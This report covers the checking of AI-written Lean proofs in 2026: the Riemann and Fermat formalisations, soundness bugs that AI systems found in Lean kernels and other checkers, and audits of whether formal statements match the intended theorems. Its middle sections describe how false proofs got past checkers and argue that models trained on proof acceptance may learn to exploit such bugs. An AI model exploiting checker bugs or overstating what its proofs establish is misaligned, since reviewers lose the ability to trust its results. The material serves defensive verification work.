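### Lean code beside a written paper

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", meaning that a smooth flow acted on by an outside force can develop a singularity in finite time. Quanta Magazine reports that 10,000 agents found the proof using an unreleased OpenAI model, and that the proof settled one of the Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI published a written paper and a Lean version of the proof together.

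The Lean version establishes that the theorem is true, but it is much weaker evidence that the paper's own proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show the problem with a school-level example in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*. They asked a chatbot to translate into Lean an incorrect proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and said that both factors were non-negative, although x − 1 is negative at x = 0. The chatbot returned a Lean proof that compiled, because it had found the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), itself. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the "translation" might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

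Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written and Lean proofs in OpenAI's release. One lemma in the paper bounds a function's derivatives using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The matching Lean lemma needs five, because it sums a different series. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong, but they argue that a referee still has to read it, at least if anyone means to use its intermediate results.

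OpenAI's next release, in October, was much larger, with 722 mathematics papers written by AI. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, says that about 45 per cent came with some Lean code. OpenAI later withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code.

The three withdrawn papers all lacked Lean code, but this is weak evidence that formal proofs keep errors out. If Lean code made no difference, three papers picked at random would all lack it about one time in six (0.55³ ≈ 0.17). The three also had the same kind of mistake, and if they shared one faulty step, they should count as one error, which would fall among the papers without code 55% of the time by chance. The papers with code may differ in other ways, such as covering topics that are easier to formalise. And a withdrawal shows only that somebody noticed a mistake.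 A better test would have experts look equally hard for errors in random samples of both groups.

For about 38 of the 290 theorems that come with code, the Lean files don't state the paper's main theorem. Buzzard noted in November that nobody had yet run the necessary checks on many of the others.

### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line in the complex plane. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, but no paper for referees to review. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes a four-page note and about 17 million lines of uncommented Lean code. A prose version had passed 250,000 pages, and Alpöge chose not to publish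 it. He also wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

Trust therefore had to come from the checkers. Eight days earlier, Buzzard had set out four questions to ask about any AI-generated proof in Lean: whether the formal statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it really proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered them in turn a day after the release.

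The first was unusually easy, because Mathlib already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same export file. Volunteers then wrote the statement in a separate file that imported only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Finally, several checkers examined the export file, so malicious code in the Lean source could not interfere with them.

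Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged the checks that he ran on the day of release.

| Check | Result | Finished (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | no errors | 16:43 |
| Replay each file through Lean's kernel | accepted all | about 18:17 |
| Nanoda on the exported proof | accepted | 19:05 |
| Con-leche on the exported proof | accepted | 21:19 |
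| Con-leche's comparison with the reference statements | all five theorems matched | 21:19 |
| Lean4lean on each file | accepted all, five of them after a rerun with a higher step limit | about 21:55 |
| Lean's kernel on the exported proof | still running | |

The five theorems are the Riemann hypothesis and four other statements, including the analogous hypothesis for a wider family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions. Older versions of two checkers could not process the proof because they did not support one of its data types, which does not count as a rejection. The current version of con-leche handled it. On 22 November Maier still listed the last row of the table as unfinished, although the communities' statement had counted Lean's official kernel among the checkers that accepted the export.

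Anthropic's model, Claude, helped with the checking as well as the proof. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that Claude wrote con-leche and a formal proof that it accepts nothing false, closely supervised by Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, traces the project to a run of kernel bugs that summer. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The result does not depend on con-leche, since nanoda and Lean's own kernel are older, separate programs. Sutherland also published the files and commands so that anyone could repeat the work without Claude.

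### What checking costs

Buzzard tried to compile the Fermat proof in a sandbox on his own computer, but it quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory. A clean build on a machine of that size takes 5 hours 52 minutes, or about 560 core-hours. That is far less than the 20 work-years the Kepler proof took, but few mathematicians own such a machine, and a referee who borrows one from the author again has to trust the author to some extent.

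The recipient can avoid most of this work by checking only the exported proof terms, since compiling the source means rerunning every tactic. The export for the Riemann proof is about 62 GB unpacked. Nanoda checked it in under 28 minutes on 80 threads, and con-leche took 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64, with about 50 GB of memory. Lean's own kernels use a single thread and take much longer. Ordinary mathematics takes very little time to check, and con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, according to de Moura.

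Someone also has to keep the proof working as Lean changes. When the Fermat team moved to a newer version of Lean and Mathlib, 26 per cent of the 29,511 proof files changed, and 19 per cent needed individual repair. Claude's own assessment, which Anthropic published, lists other faults in the code. About a fifth of the lines are copies of declarations elsewhere in the proof, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. The code proves the deep theorems only in the special cases that Fermat requires, so other mathematicians can't cite it for the general results.

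On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a proof of the same five Riemann theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original's length. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran six kernels on the shorter proof, and all accepted it after five hours. Line counts are therefore a poor measure of how much mathematics an AI system has done. They are also a poor guide to whether people understand it. Rubinstein's own guide to the argument, a 265-page draft written with AI help, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen further claims that it does not yet prove.

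### Failure rates and unfamiliar fields

Readers cannot tell from a finished proof how many attempts failed before it. Anthropic mentioned its failures on Fermat, but a company could easily leave them out. The famous theorems that AI systems finished are also a poor sample of the problems people might give them. The amount of human help varied too. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), a digest of the coverage, contrasts OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt, with Alpöge's repeated, expert-guided work with Claude.

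None of this affects trust in a finished proof, but it matters to anyone planning to rely on such systems, because the failure rate determines what a result costs and whether the system produces one at all. Anthropic reports that, in one modest trial, three personal Claude subscriptions were enough to formalise Vinogradov's theorem in three days. The theorem says that every large enough odd number is a sum of three primes.

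All these proofs also relied on Mathlib, which has over 100,000 definitions by Hales's count. The Fermat agents adapted another 106 files from two human projects. They built what Mathlib lacked, such as the Jacobians of modular curves, so a missing library need not stop an AI system if textbooks and papers define the subject precisely. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports Buzzard's view that we learn nothing new about mathematics from the result, but a great deal about what formalisation can now do.

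Doing without a library is harder when the final statement needs new definitions. The statements of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis were in Mathlib before the agents began, but the statement of the classification of finite simple groups was not. To understand what Axiom proved, a reader needs definitions contained in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. In mid-November, Buzzard had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 sporadic groups, the exceptional groups in the classification.

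## Adversarial tests of proof checkers

Confidence in all of these proofs depends on the programs that accepted them. An AI system that can write millions of lines of Lean can also search for soundness bugs, which are faults that make a checker accept a proof of something false. In 2026, several people gave AI systems that task.

Adversarial tests usually try to get a kernel to accept a proof of False, which in Lean is a proposition that should have no proof. Anything follows from a falsehood, so one accepted proof of False yields a "proof" of every theorem and of its negation. The task suits an AI system because success is easy to confirm. It also checks whether the kernel accepts incorrect proofs, a flaw that may go unnoticed for years in ordinary use because mathematicians seldom submit proofs designed to be wrong. Wrongly rejected proofs are noticed sooner, since a mathematician gets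 an error and complains.

### Searching for proofs of False

In March 2026 Tristan Stérin used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to look for soundness bugs in several proof checkers. The model produced seven proofs of False in Rocq, two in nanoda and one in lean4lean, the Lean kernel that Carneiro wrote in Lean. It found none in Lean's official kernel.

These numbers can't be used to rank the checkers, because experts gave the model different hints for different systems. A hint about which part of a kernel to examine can make a fault much easier to find, so the counts depend partly on the hints. A fair comparison would give the model the same help and the same computing budget for each checker. Even then, seven proofs of False would mean seven faults only if each exploited a different one.

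The experiment shows that a commercially available model could break three of the four checkers, including both that Lean users would use to double-check a proof. The model did not break Lean's official kernel, but this is weaker evidence that the kernel is sound, since the model may just not have been good enough to find a flaw.

### Lean's soundness bugs, July to September 2026

Four months later, Patrick Hulin found a bug in Lean's kernel with the help of a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean (2026) released a fix on 22 July in version 4.32.1. The bug could make the kernel accept a proof of any theorem, but only if a malicious metaprogram was running in the same process. A metaprogram is code inside a Lean file that Lean runs while compiling the file. Tactics are the most common kind and are normally harmless. A malicious metaprogram in the same process as the kernel already has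 cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted, so the developers did not consider the bug a new line of attack.

A more serious case followed on 25 July, when Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The disproof had no gaps, and both Lean's kernel and a copy of nanoda accepted it.

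Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of False and reported it. According to de Moura's account, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the fault was in the kernel's handling of nested inductive types. An inductive type is defined by the ways of building its values. A list, for example, is either empty or an item followed by a list. The type is nested when it appears inside another type in its own definition, like a tree whose branches form a list of trees. The kernel converts each nested definition into a simpler one, but it skipped a check during the conversion. It could therefore accept a malformed definition, and from there a proof of False.

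Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug. The front end, the untrusted part of Lean that turns source code into terms, made the check that the kernel lacked and would have reported an error. A metaprogram had to pass the definition directly to the kernel. This reversed the intended design, in which the kernel catches errors that untrusted components miss.

Nanoda made the check that the official kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug in how it handled projections, terms that take one component out of a structure. Kumar's file contained a faulty expression that got past both programs for different reasons. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda's developer had fixed it a week before Gopinathan's report, so only an out-of-date copy accepted the proof. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence, though he could not rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Breitner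 suggested that both bugs were found around the same time because models strong enough to find them had just become available.

The Lean developers had a fix an hour after the report and released it the same day as version 4.32.2. They then went over the rest of the kernel. The August release notes for version 4.33.0 list further soundness bugs. In September, for version 4.34.0, the developers fixed three more that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found with the company's internal models.

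| Fix released | Component at fault | What else would have stopped a false proof |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Opaque declarations | Comparator |
| 28 July | Nested inductive types | An up-to-date nanoda |
| 10 August | Module system | Comparator |
| 10 August | Names generated for nested inductive types | Comparator |
| 10 August | Universe levels, which keep types from containing themselves | An external checker such as nanoda |
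| 14 September | Cache of earlier equality comparisons | Nanoda |
| 14 September | Test of whether a term is a proposition | Probably lean4lean, but not nanoda |
| 14 September | Memory management in Lean's runtime | Any kernel not built on that runtime |

Six of the eight bugs were in the kernel, three times as many as NASA's error rate would predict. Either Lean's developers write code less cautiously than NASA's, or the AI systems searched more thoroughly than NASA's testers, or, probably, both.

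Only a deliberately constructed input triggers any of the three September bugs. The bugs matter to someone who checks proofs from strangers, but hardly at all to a mathematician who compiles only her own work. Proofs from an AI system trained or paid to get proofs accepted carry the same risk as proofs from strangers. After Selsam reported the caching bug, an OpenAI agent built two different exploits for it.

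The runtime bug shows that the trusted base extends below the kernel to Lean's runtime, the software that manages memory for compiled Lean programs. The runtime counts how many places use each object so that it can free the memory when the count falls to zero. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, a proof could make a counter overflow, corrupt an object and cause the official kernel to accept False. This would have worked even if the logic and the kernel's rules had been perfect. Earlier in 2026, a programmer had found another flaw in the runtime by feeding random inputs to a formally verified compression program, as described in To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!'s *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*.

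The developers also raised the minimum version of GMP, the library Lean uses for arithmetic on very large numbers. Older versions contain bugs that could have led Lean to unsound results in rare cases.

### A false Fermat proof from the compiler

While trying out GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer, security researchers at Trail of Bits found another way to prove anything in Lean, which did not involve the kernel. Their *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* includes a picture of the result, a few lines of Lean with the blue check marks that normally mean a theorem is proved.

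The fault was in the compiled code, which is part of the trusted base only when a proof uses native evaluation. Lean can evaluate an expression in two ways. The kernel can apply the logical definitions step by step, or the user can ask Lean to compile the expression to machine code, run it, and accept the answer as an axiom. The second method, native evaluation, is much faster, but it relies on the compiler and on any faster code that programmers have substituted for the logical definitions.

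The logical definition and the compiled code gave different results for one low-level function that cuts pieces out of strings. Given an extremely large position, the logical definition returned the empty string and the compiled code returned the whole original string. Lean accepted both results, which together proved that an empty string equals a non-empty one.

A careful reader could have spotted the trick by running the command that lists the axioms a theorem depends on. For the false Fermat proof, it listed Lean's three standard axioms and a fourth from native evaluation. According to Lean's guidance on validating proofs, external checkers cannot check such proofs because they have no access to the compiler, so anyone who wants external checking must avoid native evaluation. The developers merged a fix for a related memory fault about three hours after the report, but fixing the mismatch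 itself took five days.

This bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, but it was much less dangerous than the one Kumar exploited because it would have fooled only people who relied on the check marks alone.

### How much a second checker helps

The obvious defence against bugs in one checker is to run several. How well this works depends on where the faulty proof comes from.

Suppose two proof checkers each have a bug that lets through one in 10,000 proofs containing an honest mistake. If the bugs are unrelated, one such proof in 100 million will get past both checkers.

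A system that searches for a file that every checker accepts can succeed if each checker has a bug it can find and it can combine the exploits in one file, as in Kumar's file. The relevant probability is therefore that a bug exists, which is much larger than the probability of hitting one by chance. If each checker independently has an unknown bug with probability 0.3, then two checkers both have one with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and three all have one with probability 0.027. It takes six checkers to bring this probability below one in a thousand.

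This overstates the danger in one respect, because the searcher must also find the bugs and combine them. But it assumes that the checkers fail independently, and there is old evidence that separately written programs do not.

In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, students at two universities worked separately from one specification to write 27 versions of a decision procedure for an imaginary anti-missile system. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs. Most versions were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight versions failed. Programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases, so the errors in a rewritten program are not independent of the errors in the original.

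Extra checkers are less valuable when they can share a bug. Suppose there is a 0.1 chance of a bug common to every checker, perhaps because all the programmers misread the same rule, and each checker also has a chance of about 0.22 of a bug of its own. Each checker alone still has a bug with probability of about 0.3.

| Number of checkers | Chance that all have a bug, if independent | Chance with a possible shared bug |
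|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.144 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.110 |
| 6 | 0.0007 | 0.100 |

Because the checkers could share a bug, adding more of them never brings the figure below 0.1. The 0.1 is only an illustration, but the 2026 record includes shared bugs. Lean4lean had the Collatz bug too, because its code for inductive types is a port of the official kernel's. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes it as "not really an independent implementation" for that reason. Nanoda is a separate program in a different language, but it had the same flaw as the official kernel in the test for propositions.

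Several checkers are still much better than one. Nanoda would have stopped at least three of the eight Lean bugs in the table above, and every checker that shares no code with Lean's runtime was immune to the memory bug.

### Comparator

Lean's guidance separates honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead, and it treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. For these it recommends Comparator, which several people ran on the Fermat and Riemann proofs. According to the instructions for Lean's *Comparator*, the tool compiles the recipient's own file with the statement, called the challenge, and the submitted file, called the solution. It does this in a sandbox, where code can write to little besides the project's build folder, and exports the definitions and proof terms from both files as plain data. It then checks that every definition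 used in the challenge's statement is identical in the solution and that the proof uses only axioms the recipient has allowed. If these checks pass, it runs the kernel on the exported proof. The recipient can also have it run nanoda.

The exported data can't run any code, so a malicious metaprogram can't reach the kernel that decides whether to accept the proof. Comparator would therefore have stopped Hulin's bug, but not Kumar's, because there the malformed definition was part of the exported data.

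The guarantee holds only if the recipient trusts everything the challenge file imports and has not compiled the solution beforehand, since hostile code in the solution could have altered the challenge. The sandbox must also be secure, which depends on the operating system and the hardware. The sandboxing program that Comparator uses had a known hole, and the instructions include a workaround until Linux 7.1 closes it. Lean's kernel must also be correct or, if nanoda is switched on, at least one of Lean's kernel and nanoda must be.

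Comparator also lets the challenge leave a definition blank for the solver to fill in, which is easy to abuse. Suppose the challenge asks for a proposition equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, and the intended answer is "true" or "false". A solver can fill the blank with the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove that it is equivalent to itself. Comparator will accept this, so its instructions require another check of every such answer, by a person if necessary.

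### The Lean Kernel Arena

The Arena had five entries in February 2026, three of which Breitner considered serious and complete. By late November it had 36, probably in large part because AI has made checkers easier to write. This growth is encouraging if the new checkers really differ from each other.

Lean's test suite for the Arena includes 97 invalid proofs that a checker should reject, some of them modelled on the summer's bugs. In late November, 27 entries, including the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean, accepted none of them. The other nine each accepted at least one, and six of these accepted the same invalid proof, which involves nested inductive types. The six are written in five programming languages, though their names suggest that two pairs are variants of a single project. Knight and Leveson would have predicted this overlap, since nested inductive types are hard to get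 right and people get them wrong in similar ways.

Rejecting a valid proof is less serious than accepting an invalid one, because it wastes time but does not admit a false theorem. Lean4lean rejected seven of the 150 valid proofs, including one of the largest files in the suite.

The suite can only test for errors that somebody has thought of. It would have passed the official kernel on 24 July. Thirty of its test cases are corner cases with no agreed right answer, which a checker may accept or reject. The official kernel rejects several that nano-lean, the fastest entry, accepts. As far as anyone knows, these cases do not affect soundness, but they show that nobody has written down Lean's rules completely enough to settle every case.

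### Checkers with proofs of their own

Testing can't show that a checker has no bugs, so several groups have tried to prove that a checker is correct. Gödel's theorem limits what such a proof can establish, but the proof can still rule out the kind of bug that Kumar exploited. In each project, some part still has to be trusted without proof.

| Project | What its developers proved | What a user still has to trust |
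|---|---|---|
| lean4lean | That parts of a Lean kernel, written in Lean, follow the rules | The unfinished parts, and Lean's own kernel, compiler and runtime |
| MetaRocq | That a type checker for most of Rocq's logic follows the rules | An axiom that computations in the logic always finish, Rocq's kernel, and the tool that turns the checker into a running program |
| Candle | That a version of HOL Light, down to its machine code, proves only true theorems | The HOL4 prover, which checked the proof, a strong form of set theory, and a formal description of the processor |
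| Nipkow and Roßkopf's checker for Isabelle | That it accepts only proofs that follow Isabelle's core rules | Isabelle's kernel, its code generator, and the consistency of the rules |

Lean4lean shows why it matters how much of a checker has been verified. Inductive types were among the last areas its developers had left to formalise, and the Collatz bug was in that area. A partly verified kernel is likely to have its bugs in the parts that people found too difficult to verify.

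Con-leche, the verified kernel that Claude wrote, accepted none of the Arena's invalid proofs. It declined three of them, along with six valid ones, because it does not support every feature. Declining hard cases is a reasonable way to keep the kernel's correctness proof manageable. But con-leche is a Lean program, so a fault in Lean's compiler or runtime could make it give wrong results without contradicting that proof.

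Candle's proof covers the most, since it extends to the machine code and does not depend on the compiler being right. Such a proof is easier for Candle because it uses HOL Light's logic, which is simpler than Lean's, but a proof written in Lean would need translating before Candle could check it. Kumar is one of Candle's authors, and his company uses it. He published the false Collatz proof partly to publicise the company.

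### What belongs in the kernel

De Moura and Paulson took different lessons from the affair. De Moura stressed that the error was in the kernel's code, not in Lean's logic. A false proof had required two separate bugs in two programs, so independent checking still works as long as people keep both programs up to date. The Lean developers therefore promised more hardening, tests and independent kernels.

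In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson asked why the faulty code was in the kernel. He acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too and that a monstrous new one could appear tomorrow. But he objects that systems which keep proof objects, as Lean and Rocq do, seem to put everything into the kernel. HOL Light's kernel has almost no built-in support for computation beyond substituting an argument into a function. Code outside the kernel builds data types and recursive functions out of simpler logic, so a bug there produces an error message rather than a false theorem.

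Some Hacker News commenters on the post defended the larger kernels. They said that users of Lean and Rocq want to run the programs they reason about, and want the kernel to evaluate recursive functions directly, because evaluation would be slow if every step had to go through basic logic. Others doubted that many people use proofs as programs in practice, or thought the choice outdated now that AI makes formalisation fast.

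Two of the six kernel bugs from that summer were in code for nested inductive types, which HOL Light's kernel does not have. This supports Paulson's argument, but the record cannot show that his own kind of system is safer overall, because the bug hunters were working on Lean.

Some of the benefit may be available without giving up proof terms. Breitner's lean-inductive-models translates Lean's inductive types into simpler constructions, which a simpler kernel can then check. This takes the most troublesome code out of the part one has to trust. Lean-inductive-models caught both of the OpenAI agent's exploits for the caching bug. In the Arena it gave the right answer on all 97 invalid and all 150 valid proofs, and it took 36 minutes to check Mathlib, only slightly longer than the official kernel, which took nearly 34.

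### A bet on the next false proof

In September 2026, Max and Thomas, who work on formal methods, bet $256 on whether an AI-generated proof will fool experts within a year. Under the terms in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, the proof must be flawed, pass Comparator, claim a significant result, and survive at least 48 hours of discussion that includes two or more experienced Lean programmers. Kumar's proof would not have qualified, because anyone who read it, including Claude, could see that it cheated.

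Max expects models to exploit bugs in proof checkers during training. AI companies train models on theorem proving because a program can score every attempt automatically, and such training has often produced models that cheat. A model rewarded whenever Lean accepts its proof will also be rewarded for exploiting a bug in Lean. Max points out that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its models found all their kernel bugs in deliberate searches or found some while cheating in training.

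Thomas, who writes Lean metaprograms for a living, also expects more bugs and more cheating, but he thinks a false proof will be hard to disguise. Every exploit of a kernel bug has to appear in the exported file, which people can inspect. Converting Kumar's malformed definition back into ordinary Lean code would have produced an error, and a program could try this on every definition in a proof. Exploits also tend to need unusual commands, which a text search can find.

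He worries most about a small exploit inside an enormous proof. The first proof of the Riemann hypothesis had 17 million lines, and few people could say which looked odd. Thomas's automatic tests would help, but each added test is another program that a model could learn to get past. The small kernel was also supposed to make the 48 hours of expert attention unnecessary.

The bet also covers valid proofs of subtly wrong statements. No kernel would catch a mistake in the trusted statement itself, and Thomas admits that his analysis of such mistakes is thin.

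## Audits of whether the checked statement is the intended one

A kernel takes a formal statement and a proof term and checks that the term proves the statement. It never receives the English sentence the mathematician had in mind, so even a kernel with no bugs would accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

Buzzard's November post on Xena includes two lines of Lean that define a proposition called FermatsLastTheorem. The proposition states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, although it looks right and compiles. The name is only a label, so the file would also compile if the proposition were called RiemannHypothesis.

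A formal statement that is false by mistake does little harm, because nobody can prove it with a sound kernel, and anyone who tries will soon find the error. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous, because the mistake makes the proof easier. Suppose someone formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem writes "some n" instead of "every n", so the statement says that for all positive integers a, b and c there is some n ≥ 3 with aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This version has a two-line proof. If a³ + b³ = c³, then c is larger than both a and b, so a⁴ + b⁴ < c·a³ + c·b³ = c⁴. Either n = 3 or n = 4 therefore works. Lean would accept this proof, and a reader who skimmed the statement might think the author had proved Fermat's Last Theorem.

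Lean also has conventions that can hide a mistake. Every function in Lean must return a value for every input, so library authors choose a default for cases where ordinary mathematics has no answer. Bastounis and colleagues give an example in which N is the least natural number n for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. No such number exists, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. But Mathlib's function for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A Lean file can therefore define N this way, set r = 1/(N + 1), and prove that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1, even though r does not exist in ordinary mathematics.

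### Buzzard's four questions

Buzzard recommends asking four questions about an AI-written Lean proof, three of which can be answered mechanically. The recipient compiles the code and lists the axioms it uses, which exposes any use of "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The recipient then runs an independent checker in case the proof exploits a kernel bug. Breitner wrote in December that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless explicitly asked to.

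Checking whether a formal statement matches the informal one requires reading both. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports the site's audit of the 26 Lean files it had published as machine-checked results. Six kernels accepted every file. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and eight theorems now listed an additional standard axiom because Lean's library had changed, which did not affect what they proved. But thirteen statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved. Running more kernels would not have found these overstatements. The audit covered only one site's files, so the rate means little for anyone else's.

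Buzzard's figures for OpenAI's October release are similar in kind. Of the 290 or so Lean files he counted, roughly 38 (13 per cent) leave out their paper's main theorem. OpenAI had described the files only as code that went with the papers, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published before it had finished some of the formalisations. Paper 194, for instance, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not the conjecture. Buzzard considers that impressive in itself. His count covers only theorems that are missing altogether, and nobody has yet counted how many of the other 250 or so files contain a statement that differs slightly from the intended one.

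A faithful statement is easy to recognise when Mathlib already has the definitions, but Mathlib lacks most of those needed for the classification of finite simple groups. The roughly 5,600 lines of definitions behind Axiom's theorem come from Tau Ceti, an AI-written Lean library, and the file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines of that library. Buzzard thinks that by far the strongest evidence that these definitions are correct is that Axiom's system proved the theorem.

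A checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups is evidence that its definitions are right, but it only rules out errors that would make the theorem false. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, were wrong, the real Monster would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and a sound kernel would accept no proof of it. A proof could still pass if a family on the list were defined so broadly that it included groups it shouldn't, or if the definition of "simple" were so strict that it excluded some simple groups. Either error would make the theorem easier to prove, so a reviewer with limited time should look for those errors first.

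### The human audit of OpenAI's August proofs

On 1 August 2026, two months before the larger release, OpenAI announced ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, with Lean versions of the principal theorems. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) collects 18 assessments of the ten chapters. It reports that no confirmed, substantive error in any principal result survives, but the assessments differ a lot in depth.

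| Chapter | What reviewers checked | What they left open or took on trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Asymptotics of a sphere-packing bound | Constants, signs and limits, with one independent calculation of the central constant (about 0.6044) | Many of the analytic estimates |
| 2. Bounds on codes and packings | Numerical and structural claims | Steps using representation theory and compactness |
| 3. A non-sofic group | The construction | Whether conventions match in results taken from the literature |
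| 4. Connes's rigidity conjecture | The main construction | No second review |
| 5. Lower bounds for the permanent | The proofs and choice of parameters | How new the methods are |
| 6. Quantum parallel repetition | The argument, including a lemma that one review had challenged | No second review |
| 7. Hardness of the closest vector problem | The reconstruction and the exponents | Some threshold and degree calculations |
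| 8. Ehrhart's volume conjecture | The proof, in two reviews | Several analytic steps too compressed to verify |
| 9. A colouring construction | The construction, the number of colours and the final asymptotics | No second review |
| 10. Two further theorems | Both main results | One optimisation that the manuscript calls "direct" |

One reviewer of Chapter 8 asked for minor revisions and another asked for major ones. Neither found a counterexample or a false step. Sienicki and Sienicki classify the verification as incomplete.

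A reviewer of Chapter 6 objected that a condition in one lemma was reversed. In the manuscript, a bar over a symbol made it the probability of failure, but the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, so the reviewer saw the probability of success. The objection was correct for that formula, and the reviewer withdrew it after looking at the typeset page. People reading a proof, like AI systems translating one, can therefore reason correctly about the wrong statement.

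Later research further supports some of the results. A paper by Song proves a stronger version of the hardness result in Chapter 7, raising the approximation factor from n^(1/400) to nearly n^(1/8). If the two papers use the same definitions, the Chapter 7 result follows from Song's. For Chapter 4, Zhou constructed one pair of groups that refutes Connes's conjecture, while OpenAI's theorem provides an infinite family of them. Zhou's work therefore confirms that the conjecture is false, but doesn't confirm the whole theorem.

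The audit is not independent. Its authors organised the review project, wrote part of the review of Chapter 6 and used generative AI in preparing the article. They also warn against counting the 18 documents as 18 independent reviewers.

Most of this effort went into the proofs, versions of which Lean had already checked. The reviewers' standards also called for attention to how the Lean propositions relate to the published theorems, and some assessments covered this. But the summary of the ten chapters doesn't record whether anyone compared the two in each chapter. For results with a kernel-checked proof, that comparison would have been the most useful thing to record.

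### Automatic judges

Human reviewers can handle ten results, but hundreds at a time would overwhelm them. An obvious response is to ask a language model whether each formal statement expresses the intended claim.

*VeriBench* (2026) tests how well this works for statements about programs. AI agents translate Python programs into Lean and write theorems about them. A language model then judges how much of a reference set of theorems the agents' theorems cover. The benchmark's developers compared its scores with those of five human raters and found a correlation of 0.52, which rose to 0.70 after they calibrated the judge's scores on separate tasks. At 0.70, the judge's scores account for about half of the variation in the human scores. The rank correlation, which measures only how similarly the judge and the raters ordered the outputs, was about 0.32.

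The last figure matters most for deciding which statements to trust. Their calibration method rescales the judge's scores without changing their order, so it can do little for a judge that ranks outputs badly. If the scores were roughly bell-shaped, a rank correlation of 0.32 would mean that the judge and the people disagreed about which of two outputs was better about four times in ten. Such a judge could help estimate the average quality of a large batch, but it could not safely decide whether any one theorem is faithful.

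In a *VeriBench* comparison of three agents, the judge scored each agent's coverage of the reference theorems at 0.11 or less, even though the agents could write Lean that compiled. Scores this low would still indicate poor coverage if the judge were moderately inaccurate.

Meta's experience suggests that AI judges can fail on mathematics too. In spring 2026 the company announced that its AI system had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing some 45,000 declarations and 500,000 lines of code. Other AI systems did most of the checking for faithfulness. Bastounis and colleagues collect the Lean community's response. Jack McCarthy looked at one book, for which Meta reported formalising 56 per cent of the target statements, and could not find a formalised statement without a fatal error. Brian Nugent said that in algebraic geometry the system had succeeded on what Mathlib already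 contained and failed on everything else. These are forum comments on parts of the project, not a systematic audit, but a judge that worked well would not have passed a book in which a reader could find no correct statement.

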